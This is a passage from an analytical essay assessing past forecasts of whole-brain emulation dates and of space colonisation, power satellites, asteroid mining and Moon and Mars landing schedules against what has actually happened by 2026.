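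All of these years are for running a model. The roadmap gives no dates for scanning or modelling. It says that scanning needs only modest gains in microscope resolution but a good deal of automation, and that working out the properties of neurons from images needs "a research push". It describes raw computing power and money for scanning facilities as the most likely obstacles.

### Markram's ten years

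The neuroscientist Henry Markram gave a much shorter timeline. In July 2009 he told a TED conference in Oxford that his team could build a human brain in ten years. He had founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to simulate pieces of rat brain in biological detail, and he presented the human brain as the same job on a larger scale.

His method avoided the scanning problem. Blue Brain's researchers measured a sample of cells, worked out statistical rules for how each type connects, and used a computer to generate a circuit that followed those rules. The result is a typical piece of cortex, not a copy of any individual's, so even complete success would have met only the loose definition of uploading, which Sandberg and Bostrom call species-generic emulation.

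By 2015 Blue Brain had published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, compared with about 86 billion neurons in a human brain. The European Union had adopted Markram's larger plan, the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking its management and narrow aims. After a mediator's report, the project replaced its leadership and gave up the simulated brain as its central goal. It never produced a simulated human brain, but many neuroscientists use what it did deliver: a detailed atlas of the human brain, two computers with brain-inspired circuits, and EBRAINS, a shared platform for data and software.

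Markram's forecast failed in 2019. It is the clearest miss among uploading forecasts, partly because few others gave a date that close. Markram never controlled the full budget, but he did not make his forecast conditional on controlling it when he spoke in Oxford, and the shortfall was too large for a change of managers to explain.

### Sandberg's model of 2014

Five years after Markram's talk, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to date all three steps together. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats the process many times. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios with these inputs:

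- The level of detail centres on level 5, give or take one level.
- The computing budget is between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
- Computing power per dollar follows an S-shaped curve, fitted to past data, that eventually levels off.
- Serious work on scanning whole brains starts at some point in the next 30 years and takes about ten more, with a standard deviation of ten.
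- The neuroscience needed to interpret a scan starts at the same time, but its duration is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The upload date in each scenario is the year when computing, neuroscience and scanning are all ready. The median was 2064, and the middle half of the scenarios fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Computing was the last to be ready in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

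These dates cover only the runs in which uploading happens. In 20% of the runs, computers stopped improving before they were good enough for uploading. If those runs are included, the chance of an upload by 2064 is 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s. Sandberg warned against taking the 20% seriously as a probability. He also left out the possibility that brains are impossible to emulate, because he saw no way to estimate its probability.

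In the Overcoming Bias blog post *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected that the levelling-off in an earlier version of the model made computing prices hit a permanent floor far too early, by about 2040. Sandberg's revised paper uses newer price data and includes a run without a floor.

| Price data and curve | Median | Middle half | Runs where computers never suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
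| Newer data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| Steady exponential, no floor | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None |

Removing the floor moved the date half a century later. An exponential curve fitted to the whole record follows its slow average growth and misses the faster growth after 2000, whereas the S-shaped curves follow that faster growth before they flatten. In the first row, more than half of the runs never produce an upload, so the unconditional median is "never" rather than 2059.

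The middle halves in the last two rows do not overlap, although only the shape of one curve changed. A reader who saw only "2053 to 2080" would badly underestimate the uncertainty. Sandberg acknowledged that his model was in many ways just a combination of his own guesses. The model is useful for showing which guesses matter and why it matters which technology arrives last. If computing comes last, society gets decades of warning as researchers emulate larger and larger animals. The breakthrough could be sudden if neuroscience comes last, and cheap computers could then run huge numbers of uploads at once.

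### What neuroscientists expected in 2024

The forecasters discussed so far were roboticists, futurists and philosophers, along with one neuroscientist who was raising money. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists online. Between August and October 2024 they invited people who had published on the physical basis of memory and people listed in the programmes of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They received 312 responses, 33 from the memory researchers and 279 from the conference group, and 230 people finished the questionnaire.

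The survey defined a whole brain emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that their behaviour would be indistinguishable. For each of three species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that at least one member's brain would have been emulated.

| Species | Median 10% year | Median 50% year | Median 90% year |
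|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a one-millimetre worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median among human respondents is 61 years later than Sandberg's and more than 80 years later than Kurzweil's date. Part of the gap with Sandberg arises because respondents could answer "never", while his median excludes those cases. After 2095 the only choices were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never", so a respondent who picked 2125 as the nearest option may have meant anything from about 2110 to 2137.

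The outer columns show how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed. For humans and mice, the 90% year is about 1.7 times as far away as the 50% year. The RAND panels' answers sixty years earlier had a similar ratio, 1.8, and those panels turned out to be overconfident about the Moon.

Respondents disagreed most clearly about memory. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely it was that a perfectly preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues would answer much as they did. If the structure of a dead brain doesn't hold a person's memories, no scan of it can produce an upload in the strict sense.

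Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied, which weakens the survey. The invitation did not mention emulation, though, which should have limited how many enthusiasts it attracted. Another weakness is that expertise made no clear difference to the answers about memory. That could mean that the dates are robust, or that nobody's training helps much in estimating them.

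### Maps without emulations

*C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring map, or connectome, in 1986, but a map and a computer have not been enough to emulate its brain. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation, and they calculated that computers could already run a fairly coarse model of a honeybee's 950,000 neurons. But according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, simulation of the worm's brain had made no progress by the start of the 2010s. On New Year's Day 2010, the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a resolution to simulate all 302 neurons, which led to the volunteer project OpenWorm.

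It has still not been done. In April 2026 the essay *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, in The Transmitter, proposed the worm as the test bed for a first real attempt to build a brain model from its molecules, wiring and cells. The worm shows that, at least for small animals, the bottleneck was the step between scanning and computing.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which set out to update the 2008 roadmap, is the most thorough account of the field. It distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary, for example, may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would answer from the writer's memory of the event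 or report that there was none. Max Schons, the project's leader, told the Allen Institute that large language models are in a sense brain simulators.

No existing model of an animal's brain meets this standard. Zanichelli and colleagues rated published models on ten dimensions, such as the accuracy of the wiring and the ability to learn, and none scored highly on all of them.

| Animal | Wiring map | Best models |
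|---|---|---|
| Worm | About ten complete maps | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete for adults of both sexes | Predict circuits used in feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, correction under way | Reproduce eye-position control and some swimming responses |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
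| Human | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Brain-sized networks of simplified neurons |

The most successful models so far are whole-brain models of the fly, which are built from its actual connectome and correctly predict how some circuits respond, including those for feeding. But as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out, feeding is an instinct that all flies share. No model has reproduced something that one particular fly learned, which uploading in the strict sense requires. The brain-sized human simulations are weaker evidence still, because although they show that a large cluster of processors can handle that many units, their wiring does not come from any person's brain.

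A connectome leaves out much of what a model needs. Electron microscopes show where two cells touch, but little about which chemicals pass between them or which receptors and ion channels they carry. Those molecules determine how strong a connection is and how readily a cell fires. Most models also omit neuromodulators, chemicals that change the behaviour of whole circuits at once. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording activity in a living brain and adjusting the model to match. The most complete recordings so far capture about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons at once. Very few data sets combine the wiring and activity of the same individual.

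Recordings of mammal brain activity may never catch up with maps of brain structure, because a microscope can spend years scanning a dead brain but not a living one. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn the rules that link structure to function in worms, flies and fish, and then apply them to maps of mammal brains. Hanson proposed the same plan in 1994, but the model it requires of each brain unit is hard to find and still missing.

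If simple models are enough, computing limits emulation less than the roadmap suggested. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would need only about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one modern processor can supply. But the simulation's one to two terabytes of data would not fit in that processor's memory, and moving data is now a tighter constraint than arithmetic. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected processing to be the harder problem. Arithmetic could become the limit again if emulation needs level 5 or 6.

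Scanning has become much cheaper but is still very expensive. The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that human checking of the traced cells would add $7 billion to $21 billion. Newer software makes far fewer errors and may reduce the cost of checking to about that of imaging. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Sandberg's model did not include the cost of scanning, which may be why scanning was so rarely the last step to be ready.

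### The forecasts in late 2026

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1994 | Uploads before designed human-level AI | None | Open, looks unlikely |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | One person uploaded by a Manhattan Project | 2040 | Open, condition unmet |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Successful uploading | End of the 2030s | Open |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Level 4 computing for $1 million, fast trend | 2019 | Missed at ordinary precision |
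| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human emulation possible, if level 5 is enough | Before mid-century | Open |
| Markram, 2009 | Simulated human brain | 2019 | Failed |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | 2064 (median) | Open |
| Neuroscientists, 2024 | Worm, mouse and human emulation | 2045, 2065 and 2125 (medians) | Open |

Only one forecast of a complete human brain has reached its date, and it failed. That single result is almost no evidence about the accuracy of the others, most of which had horizons of thirty years or more. Their dates were also further out than the decade or two the founders mistakenly promised, so they have not yet failed as the founders' forecasts did.

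Animal emulations will test these forecasts earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom's conclusion implies that emulating a simple mammal should become possible between about 2030 and 2040. Hundreds of scientists took six years to map the fly's brain, and according to MIT's McGovern Institute, researchers expect mapping the mouse's to take another 10 to 15. If that is right, even the map will not be ready until the second half of the 2030s, and judging by the worm, an emulation may still be missing forty years after that. Kurzweil's date is less plausible still, since it requires a human scan at about the time researchers hope to finish mapping the mouse.

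More money could change this. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so nobody has tested how fast a large programme could go. The Human Brain Project suggests that money alone may not be enough, although it spent most of its budget on other things. A simulated worm that behaves like a particular living worm, including what that worm has learned, would be much better evidence of progress than another brain-sized simulation. The neuroscientists' median forecast for achieving this is 2045.

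## Space colonies dated by engineering design

Forecasters of mind uploading had to guess how brains work. The designers of space colonies started from firmer ground, because engineers in the 1970s already knew the physics of a spinning, airtight habitat. They could show that one would hold together, estimate its cost, find a product to pay for it, and read off a date:

completion date = year funding starts + preparation + construction

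A design study estimates the last two terms. The first depends on politicians and investors, and the designers usually assumed it would come soon.

NASA's *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980-2000* (1976) calls this kind of work normative forecasting, in which the forecaster starts from a goal and asks whether the necessary technology will be ready in time. Moravec took the opposite approach, exploratory forecasting, when he projected the price of computing forward to see what it would make possible.

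### O'Neill's cylinders

Gerard O'Neill, a particle physicist at Princeton University, began designing space colonies in 1969 as an exercise for the keenest students in an introductory physics course. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), he argued that people could build pleasant, self-sufficient habitats within two decades using only existing materials.

O'Neill's habitats were pairs of sealed cylinders that spin so that people standing on the inner wall feel their normal weight. To match Earth's gravity g, a cylinder of radius R must turn once every 2π√(R/g) seconds, or 114 seconds for a radius of 3.2 km. Steel bands around the cylinder hold in the air and support the soil and their own weight. By O'Neill's formula, a cylinder of that size needs the equivalent of a steel layer about 70 cm thick, at stresses that bridge engineers were already discussing in the 1920s. The same steel could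 not support its own weight at a radius much above 13 km, so his largest design had a wide margin.

| Model | Length | Radius | One rotation | People in the pair | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 km | 100 m | 21 seconds | 10,000 | 1988 |
| 2 | 3.2 km | 320 m | 36 seconds | 100,000 to 200,000 | 1996 |
| 3 | 10 km | 1 km | 63 seconds | 200,000 to 2 million | 2002 |
| 4 | 32 km | 3.2 km | 114 seconds | 200,000 to 20 million | 2008 |

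The higher population figures are roughly the most people that farms inside the colony could feed. O'Neill called the dates "earliest" estimates. For Model 1, he assumed that 2,000 workers could each install 42 tonnes a year, about the rate for building large bridges, so they could install 500,000 tonnes in six years.

O'Neill put the cost of Model 1 at $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than Apollo. More than half of that was for transport, even though only 10,000 tonnes, or 2% of the material, would come from Earth. The rest would come from the Moon, since lifting a kilogram to the colony from there takes less than a twentieth of the energy needed from Earth. An electric launcher, which he later called a mass driver, would accelerate a 9 kg load along a magnetic track every second. Running a quarter of the time, it would deliver about 430,000 tonnes in six years.

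O'Neill's 1974 plan was weakest on income. He calculated that Model 1 would save $200 billion in transport while Model 2 was being built, because workers could make tools and structures from lunar material instead of shipping them from Earth. But only a customer who already wanted a second colony would benefit from that saving.

### An export to pay for it

O'Neill settled on electricity as the product. *Electricity from Space* (2016) recounts that the engineer Peter Glaser had proposed the solar power satellite in *Science* in November 1968. The satellite would collect sunlight in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where it would almost always be in sunlight, and beam the energy down as microwaves. The obstacle was the cost of launching such a large object from Earth. Colonists could avoid most of that cost by building the satellites from lunar material.

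O'Neill (1976), in *Space Colonies*, combined these ideas into a business plan with four premises:

- The Space Shuttle, then in development, would fly cheaply and often.
- Electric launchers would supply material from the Moon.
- Utilities on Earth would buy power from satellites that colonists had built.
- Each colony would build further colonies, so that output grew exponentially.

Gerard O'Neill wrote that the first colony could be in place before 1990 "if we were to start now". By 1993, its satellites could be sending more energy to Earth than the Alaska oil pipeline carried. Emigration could exceed population growth by about 2018, and more people might live in space than on Earth by 2150. In under two years, he had already moved his date for the largest colonies from 2008 to about 2025.

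The later dates depended heavily on how fast colonies could build new ones, and nobody had any data on that. In 1974 O'Neill assumed that the number of colonies would double every six years from about 2014. In 1976 he assumed that a colony could build another in two years. Growing from 10,000 people to ten billion takes 20 doublings, which would take 120 years under the first assumption and 40 under the second.

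In the summer of 1975, 28 physical and social scientists spent ten weeks at NASA's Ames Research Center examining O'Neill's proposal. They designed a wheel-shaped colony for 10,000 people, with a shield of 10 million tonnes of lunar material to block cosmic rays. O'Neill had expected a colony's air, soil and steel to provide enough protection. The shield weighed twenty times as much as the structure inside it, and supplying the material would take ten years at the planned mining rate. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a colony could build another in two years.

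*Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*, the chapter of their report on schedules and money, sets out a 22-year schedule that starts with the decision to go ahead, not on a calendar date. It allows five years for research on Earth, three to five for tests in orbit, five to set up operations on the Moon and at the colony site, six to build the habitat, and four to finish the shield and bring in the colonists. A project that began in 1976 would have finished in 1998, ten years after O'Neill's date for Model 1.

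Cost estimates for a first colony differed by a factor of six, mainly because the designers disagreed about what to include. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave one of the lower figures.

| Estimate, mid-1970s | $ billion | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill's "spartan" version | 33 | No crew rotation, an oxygen atmosphere, little resupply |
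| *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony* | 64.5 | Direct costs only |
| NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, revised | 140 | Crew rotation, nitrogen in the air, heavier power plants |
| *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper* | 190.8 | The 22-year plan, with 20% for overheads |
| NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, first attempt | 200 | Also a new shuttle, nuclear tugs and orbital bases |

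Interest mattered as much as hardware, so the plan's profitability depended on how soon it could sell electricity. The MIT group added $83.2 billion to its direct costs for the 10% annual charge that the US government applied to such projects. The U.S. Congress's *SPS Hearings, 94th Congress January 1976* (1976) contain a version that cost $178 billion over 14 years and returned more than 2.7 times its costs, including interest. The summer study found a return of only 1.02 times its costs over 70 years at the same 10% rate. Its colonists would not start commercial production of power satellites until year 22, and at 10% interest an eleven-year delay reduces the value of a dollar to about 35 cents. With a 2% margin, almost any overrun would make the project lose money.

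### The Shuttle and its successors

The largest overrun was in the first premise, transport, which made up $114.3 billion of the summer study's costs. The study estimated that the Shuttle would carry cargo for $440 a kilogram, excluding the price of the vehicle, and that a larger rocket, not yet designed in detail, would do it for $200. The timetable had 3,000 workers a year going to orbit in the busiest years, thirty to a flight, which would have required 100 Shuttle flights a year for crews alone.

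NASA had justified the Shuttle in the early 1970s with plans for around fifty flights a year. The fleet made 135 flights between 1981 and 2011, never more than nine in a year, and carried at most eight people at a time. Towards the end, NASA put the average cost of a mission at about $450 million. With a full load of about 27 tonnes, that is roughly $3,900 a kilogram in 1975 dollars, nine times the study's figure. Dividing the programme's total cost by the number of flights gives about $1.5 billion per flight, which makes the cost per kilogram thirty times the study's figure.

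If every transport cost in the summer study had risen ninefold, the first colony would have cost about $1.3 trillion, or three-quarters of America's 1975 gross domestic product.

Launch prices eventually fell. SpaceX charges about $70 million for a Falcon 9, which can lift some 17 tonnes to low orbit while still landing its first stage for reuse. That is roughly $4,000 a kilogram, or $670 in 1975 dollars, within a factor of two of the summer study's forecast for the Shuttle. The price of reaching the colony site is further from the forecast. O'Neill allowed $425 a pound in 1972, equivalent to about $7,200 a kilogram today. By the summer study's estimate, each tonne delivered there requires four tonnes in low orbit, so delivery using a Falcon 9 would cost about $16,000 a kilogram.

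Launch rates are now well above those in the old plans, though they reached the planned level some forty years late. SpaceX launched about 165 Falcon rockets in 2025, mostly to carry its own Starlink satellites, which provide paid internet access to people on Earth. Cheap launch may be necessary for O'Neill's plan, but it has not been enough to produce a colony.

### Moon rock and power satellites

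The premise about lunar material remains mostly untested. O'Neill and colleagues built working models of the mass driver from 1977 onwards, which showed that the principle was sound, but nobody has put one on the Moon. American, Soviet and Chinese missions have brought back about 386 kg of lunar rock and soil in total, an amount that O'Neill's proposed launcher would have thrown in 43 seconds.

Power satellites received a more serious examination. Heppenheimer's *Toward Distant Suns* (1979) included technical feasibility and an acceptable cost among its conditions for building them. The US Department of Energy and NASA studied both questions in the late 1970s for satellites launched from Earth. In 1981 a National Research Council committee advised the government not to fund their development for the next decade, and the programme ended. In 2023 a California Institute of Technology experiment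 beamed a detectable amount of power from orbit to a rooftop. But in January 2024 NASA estimated that electricity from the satellite designs it had examined could cost 12 to 80 times as much as electricity generated on the ground.

The summer study's forecasts of the electricity market were also wrong. It assumed the market would grow by 5% a year, which would multiply demand more than elevenfold in fifty years, but Americans used only a little over twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 1975. The study forecast that the first commercial power satellites would supply electricity at 0.85 cents a kilowatt-hour (roughly 5 cents in today's money), and that their cheapest competitor would be nuclear power at 1.41 cents. O'Neill correctly expected sunlight to become a cheap source of electricity, but he thought ground-based solar power uncompetitive for most purposes. New solar farms on the ground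 now produce electricity for about 4 cents a kilowatt-hour on average worldwide, not counting the storage needed to supply it after dark.

O'Neill responded to the cost problem by planning a smaller start, but nobody funded that version either. A paper in *Space Solar Power Review Vol 12 Num 3&4* cites the plan, which was based on workshops in 1978 and 1979 and would have reached the start of power-satellite construction for $5 billion to $10 billion.

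### The Hudson Institute's several futures

NASA also paid for a scenario-based forecast from the Hudson Institute, a think tank founded by Herman Kahn, who had earlier worked at RAND. *Long-Term Prospects for Developments in Space* (Brown and Kahn, 1977) described eight possible futures, from "Tragic" to "Utopian Far-Out", and included several long histories of space from the viewpoint of a historian living in about 2077. Brown and Kahn considered a moderate scenario the most reasonable and used the others as limiting cases.

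Their numbers diverge quickly because small differences in growth compound. They wrote that 2% annual growth in space industry would be "barely interesting", while 20% would soon resemble science fiction. O'Neill's doubling every two years implies 41% a year. The most important technical variable was the cost of reaching orbit. They expected a round trip on the Shuttle to cost $300 to $400 a pound, and their table for fairly optimistic conditions put the cost at $10 to $30 a pound by 2000. Rockets still cost thousands of dollars a pound that year.

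The table gives their projections for 2025, taking the money figures as 1975 dollars. The last column converts recent totals to the same dollars.

| In 2025 | Pessimistic | Moderate | Optimistic | Actual, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space budgets and private investment | $45 billion | $110 billion | $1 trillion | $25 billion |
| Value of production in space | None | $10 billion | $400 billion | Almost none |
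| People in space | Not given | Not given | 60,000 | 10 |

The actual investment figure is the sum of about $135 billion of government spending in 2024 and perhaps $15 billion of private investment. It leaves out some of what large companies spend from their own revenue, but doubling the total would only bring it close to the pessimistic figure.

The pessimistic scenario came closest on funding, but its account of events was mostly wrong. In it, a "New Class" hostile to technology cuts the American space budget by a third by 2000, and the Soviet Union, China and Brazil overtake the United States early in the 21st century. NASA's budget in 2000 was larger, after inflation, than in 1975. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, and Brazil has never put a satellite into orbit with its own rocket. The briefly sketched "Conservative" scenario better describes what happened. In it, both military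 and civilian agencies use the Shuttle less than expected, and governments often cut back projects they have already funded.

The optimistic scenario put 800 people in space in 2000. Three people were there that November, when the first crew moved into the International Space Station. Brown and Kahn also guessed that a few days in orbit might cost a tourist $100,000 by about 2000. The first paying visitor, Dennis Tito, went in 2001, close to the predicted date, but he reportedly paid $20 million, about seventy times their estimate after adjusting for inflation.

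In *Space Ventures and Society*, Brown (1985) revised the work after Kahn's death and still intended the moderate scenario to be the most likely. The main change was in emphasis, as he now thought the outcome depended chiefly on the values rich societies adopted, such as how much they cared about safety and the environment. In an appendix, Barry Bruce-Briggs searched the history of earlier frontiers for lessons. Brown drew from it the discouraging lesson that history offered solid hope only if space returned enough wealth, knowledge or power to those who invested in it.

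Giving several futures was more honest about uncertainty than giving one date. But eight scenarios ranging from disaster to utopia are bound to include one close to the truth, and nobody can test their calibration without probabilities. The one scenario that both reports favoured was too optimistic. Brown and Kahn also listed "ammunition for bureaucratic and political action" among the reasons for writing such scenarios, and hoped exciting images of the future would raise public interest in NASA.

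### The asteroid miners of the 2010s

O'Neill expected his third model of colony to import its raw materials from the asteroids, which contain the carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen that the Moon lacks. In the 2010s several companies tried to start with asteroid mining. Planetary Resources announced its plans in April 2012, with Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt among its investors, and spoke of having a propellant depot in space by 2020. Deep Space Industries followed in January 2013, intending to send out small prospecting craft in 2015 and begin bringing back samples soon afterwards.

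These forecasts repeated the logic of the design studies. Astronomers knew roughly what asteroids contain, and spacecraft could already reach them. The companies proposed to sell platinum-group metals on Earth, or to split water into hydrogen and oxygen and sell them as rocket fuel. But bringing large amounts of platinum to Earth would lower its price, and fuel could be sold in orbit only if there were customers there. In the 2010s there were hardly any, so the companies faced the same difficulty as O'Neill's Model 1 in 1974.

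Planetary Resources launched two small test satellites, ran short of money, and sold its assets to a blockchain company in 2018. A maker of spacecraft components bought Deep Space Industries soon afterwards. Neither had sent anything to an asteroid. A newer company, AstroForge, launched a probe towards one in February 2025 and lost contact with it within about a day.

Government missions have brought back a little over 120 grams of asteroid material. NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned nearly all of it and cost more than $1 billion, or around $9 million a gram. A mining company would not need such careful science and could spread its costs over a larger load, but it would have to cut the cost per gram more than ten-thousandfold before platinum sales could cover the cost of the trip.

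### The economy off Earth in 2025 and 2026

The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, estimated the space economy at $613 billion for 2024. Adjusted for inflation, that is close to the total in Brown and Kahn's moderate scenario for 2025. The match does not show that the scenario was correct, because the two totals measure different things. The Space Foundation's figure consists mostly of goods and services that people make and use on the ground.

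In the Satellite Industry Association's narrower count for 2024, commercial satellite companies and their suppliers earned about $293 billion. Of this, $155 billion came from ground equipment, largely satellite-navigation receivers such as those in phones and cars, and $108 billion from services such as television and broadband. Satellite manufacturers on Earth earned $20 billion, and launch companies earned $9 billion. All of this revenue depends on satellites, but hardly any of it comes from production in space.

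Space manufacturing is tiny in scale. In 2022 the company Redwire sold a university laboratory about two grams of crystal grown on the International Space Station for about $4,000, equivalent to some $2 million a kilogram. Another firm has drawn several kilometres of specialised optical fibre on the station. Varda Space Industries flies small unmanned capsules that process drugs in weightlessness. The first returned in February 2024 with crystals of an HIV medicine, and others have followed. These are mostly trials, and their customers are often governments. Brown and Kahn's moderate projection for 2025 was $10 billion, or about $60 billion in today's money.

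The other part of off-Earth economic activity is paid work by people. The International Space Station normally houses seven people and China's Tiangong station three. The most people ever in orbit at once was 19, in September 2024, when crews overlapped and a private flight was under way. None of them lived there permanently, so the population of space settlements is zero. NASA spends about $3 billion a year on its share of the International Space Station, including transport. Most of the people this money pays work on Earth, but even the whole sum is half of 1% of the Space Foundation's total.

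### Whether missing money excuses the dates

O'Neill's defenders reply that nobody ever tried his plan. This defense fits what he wrote. His 1974 table gave the earliest possible dates, his 1976 article began its timetable with "if", and the summer study counted years from a decision that no government took. The timing was also poor, because O'Neill was asking for another Apollo just after the country had cut most of the first one's workforce. According to *After Skylab, 1973-1991*, employment at NASA's contractors had fallen from 377,000 in the mid-1960s to 100,000 by October 1973. Omni later quoted him as saying of his ideas that there was "nothing I regret or would like to retract".

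The reply has limits, because O'Neill's plan was supposed to attract money by making a profit. It was meant to return 2.7 times its cost with interest, yet it lacked investors. This may be because few governments or companies will wait 24 years for their money, as O'Neill's timetable required. Potential backers may also not have believed the figures, and on launch costs they would have been right. O'Neill also made an unconditional forecast about public support, suggesting that space colonisation might become at least as powerful a movement as environmentalism. A House subcommittee called for a larger space budget in 1975, but two years later Senator William Proxmire, who oversaw NASA's funding, said the idea would not get a penny.

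Several of the premises could be tested without building a colony. The Shuttle was funded, but its price was at least nine times what had been projected. Demand for electricity grew at less than half the assumed rate. The premises about food and air have been partly tested too. O'Neill calculated that 111 acres could feed 10,000 people, or 90 to the acre. From 1991 to 1993, eight volunteers lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse complex in Arizona, and farmed about half an acre, or 16 people to the acre. They lost a lot of weight, and the managers had to pump in oxygen when the level inside fell dangerously low. Cloudy weather contributed, and a colony would have had constant sunshine, so this one trial cannot show that O'Neill's farms would fail. It does show that closed ecologies, unlike the steel bands, were not yet settled engineering.

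The dates of 1988 to 2008 count as untested under the rules for conditional forecasts, because the funding never came. Those rules do not exempt the prices and growth rates that made the dates look affordable, and most of those that can be checked were wrong.

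## Moon and Mars dates from programme schedules

O'Neill could not start the programme his dates depended on. Presidents, space agencies and rocket companies often can, so the years they name for a landing are schedules, which differ from forecasts because their author controls part of the outcome. President Kennedy, unlike anyone on RAND's space panel, could ask Congress for the money to reach the Moon.

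A date in a schedule can also help win money, and it gives engineers a deadline. When Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, presented his Mars rocket in Mexico in 2016, he said his aim was "to make Mars seem possible" (Inverse, 2021). A year later, he said the most important thing he wanted to convey was instead that "we have figured out how to pay for it" (SpaceX, *Making Life Multiplanetary*, 2017, transcript). An early date helps with both aims, even if the person who sets it expects to miss it.

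NASA's schedule has astronauts landing on the Moon in 2028. In early November 2026, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave NASA a 30% chance of landing them by the end of 2028 and a 42% chance by the end of 2029, according to Thomas, in *Elon Musk Says Starship Needs Just 6–8 Refueling Launches to Reach Moon*. The traders' median date was therefore after 2029. Their figures also imply that if NASA misses 2028, it has about a one in six chance of landing in 2029 (12 points out of the remaining 70).

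### When a schedule counts as a prediction

A scheduled date is a prediction if its author says the event will happen by then and does not make it depend on somebody else's decision. In 2016 Musk said that a landing might come in about ten years "if things go super well", but that he didn't want to say it would. The Planetary Society's *SpaceX CEO Elon Musk updates Mars colonization plans* (2017) reports that he called a crewed flight in 2024 "aspirational". By December 2020 he was "highly confident" of landing people by 2026, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk is Highly Confident SpaceX Will Land Humans on Mars*. It is fair to score the 2020 date as a prediction, and it has failed. The earlier two are closer to targets. Defector faults the press for reporting Musk's timelines as plausible predictions.

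A company's documents can be more cautious than its founder's statements. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, American securities law required it to list its risks. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* quotes the company's warning that lunar and interplanetary industries rely on "unproven technologies". The same prospectus gave a date for a much nearer goal. Fortune (2026) reported in May that SpaceX expected Starship, its largest rocket, to begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year, which it did on 28 September.

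Government dates usually depend on a legislature for funding. If Congress refuses the money, the engineering estimate is untested, like O'Neill's. But a president who announces a landing by a certain year is also predicting that the country will pay for it, and that prediction can be wrong. A commission that recommends a date predicts less, since it may only be describing what it would like the government to do.

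Schedulers also revise their dates, and the last revision before a success will always look accurate. A fair score uses the first date, or compares dates that were set the same number of years in advance.

### Seventy years of dates

In the early 1950s, the German-born rocket engineer Wernher von Braun published the first detailed engineering plan for a crewed Mars expedition, with ten ships and seventy people. He wrote in *Collier's* magazine in 1954 that it would be "a century or more" before anyone was ready to go. By August 1969, a month after the first Moon landing, he was proposing to land people on Mars in 1982.

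| Year stated | Who | Target | Date named | Horizon, years | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Von Braun | People on Mars | 2054 or later | 100 or more | Open |
| 1961 | Kennedy | Moon landing | End of 1969 | 8.6 | Met, July 1969 |
| 1969 | Space Task Group | Mars landing | 1981 to 1986 | 12 to 17 | Never funded |
| 1986 | National Commission on Space | Return to the Moon | 2005 | 19 | Never funded |
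| 1986 | National Commission on Space | Mars landing | 2015 | 29 | Never funded |
| 1990 | Space Exploration Initiative | Mars landing | 2019 | 29 | Never funded |
| 2004 | Vision for Space Exploration | Return to the Moon | 2020 | 16 | Cancelled, missed |
| 2019 | Artemis | Return to the Moon | 2024 | 5 | Missed |
| 2026 | Artemis | Return to the Moon | 2028 | 2 | Open |
| 2016 | Musk | People on Mars | 2025 | 9 | Missed |
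| 2020 | Musk | People on Mars | 2026 | 6 | Missed |
| 2022 | Musk | People on Mars | 2029 | 7 | Open |
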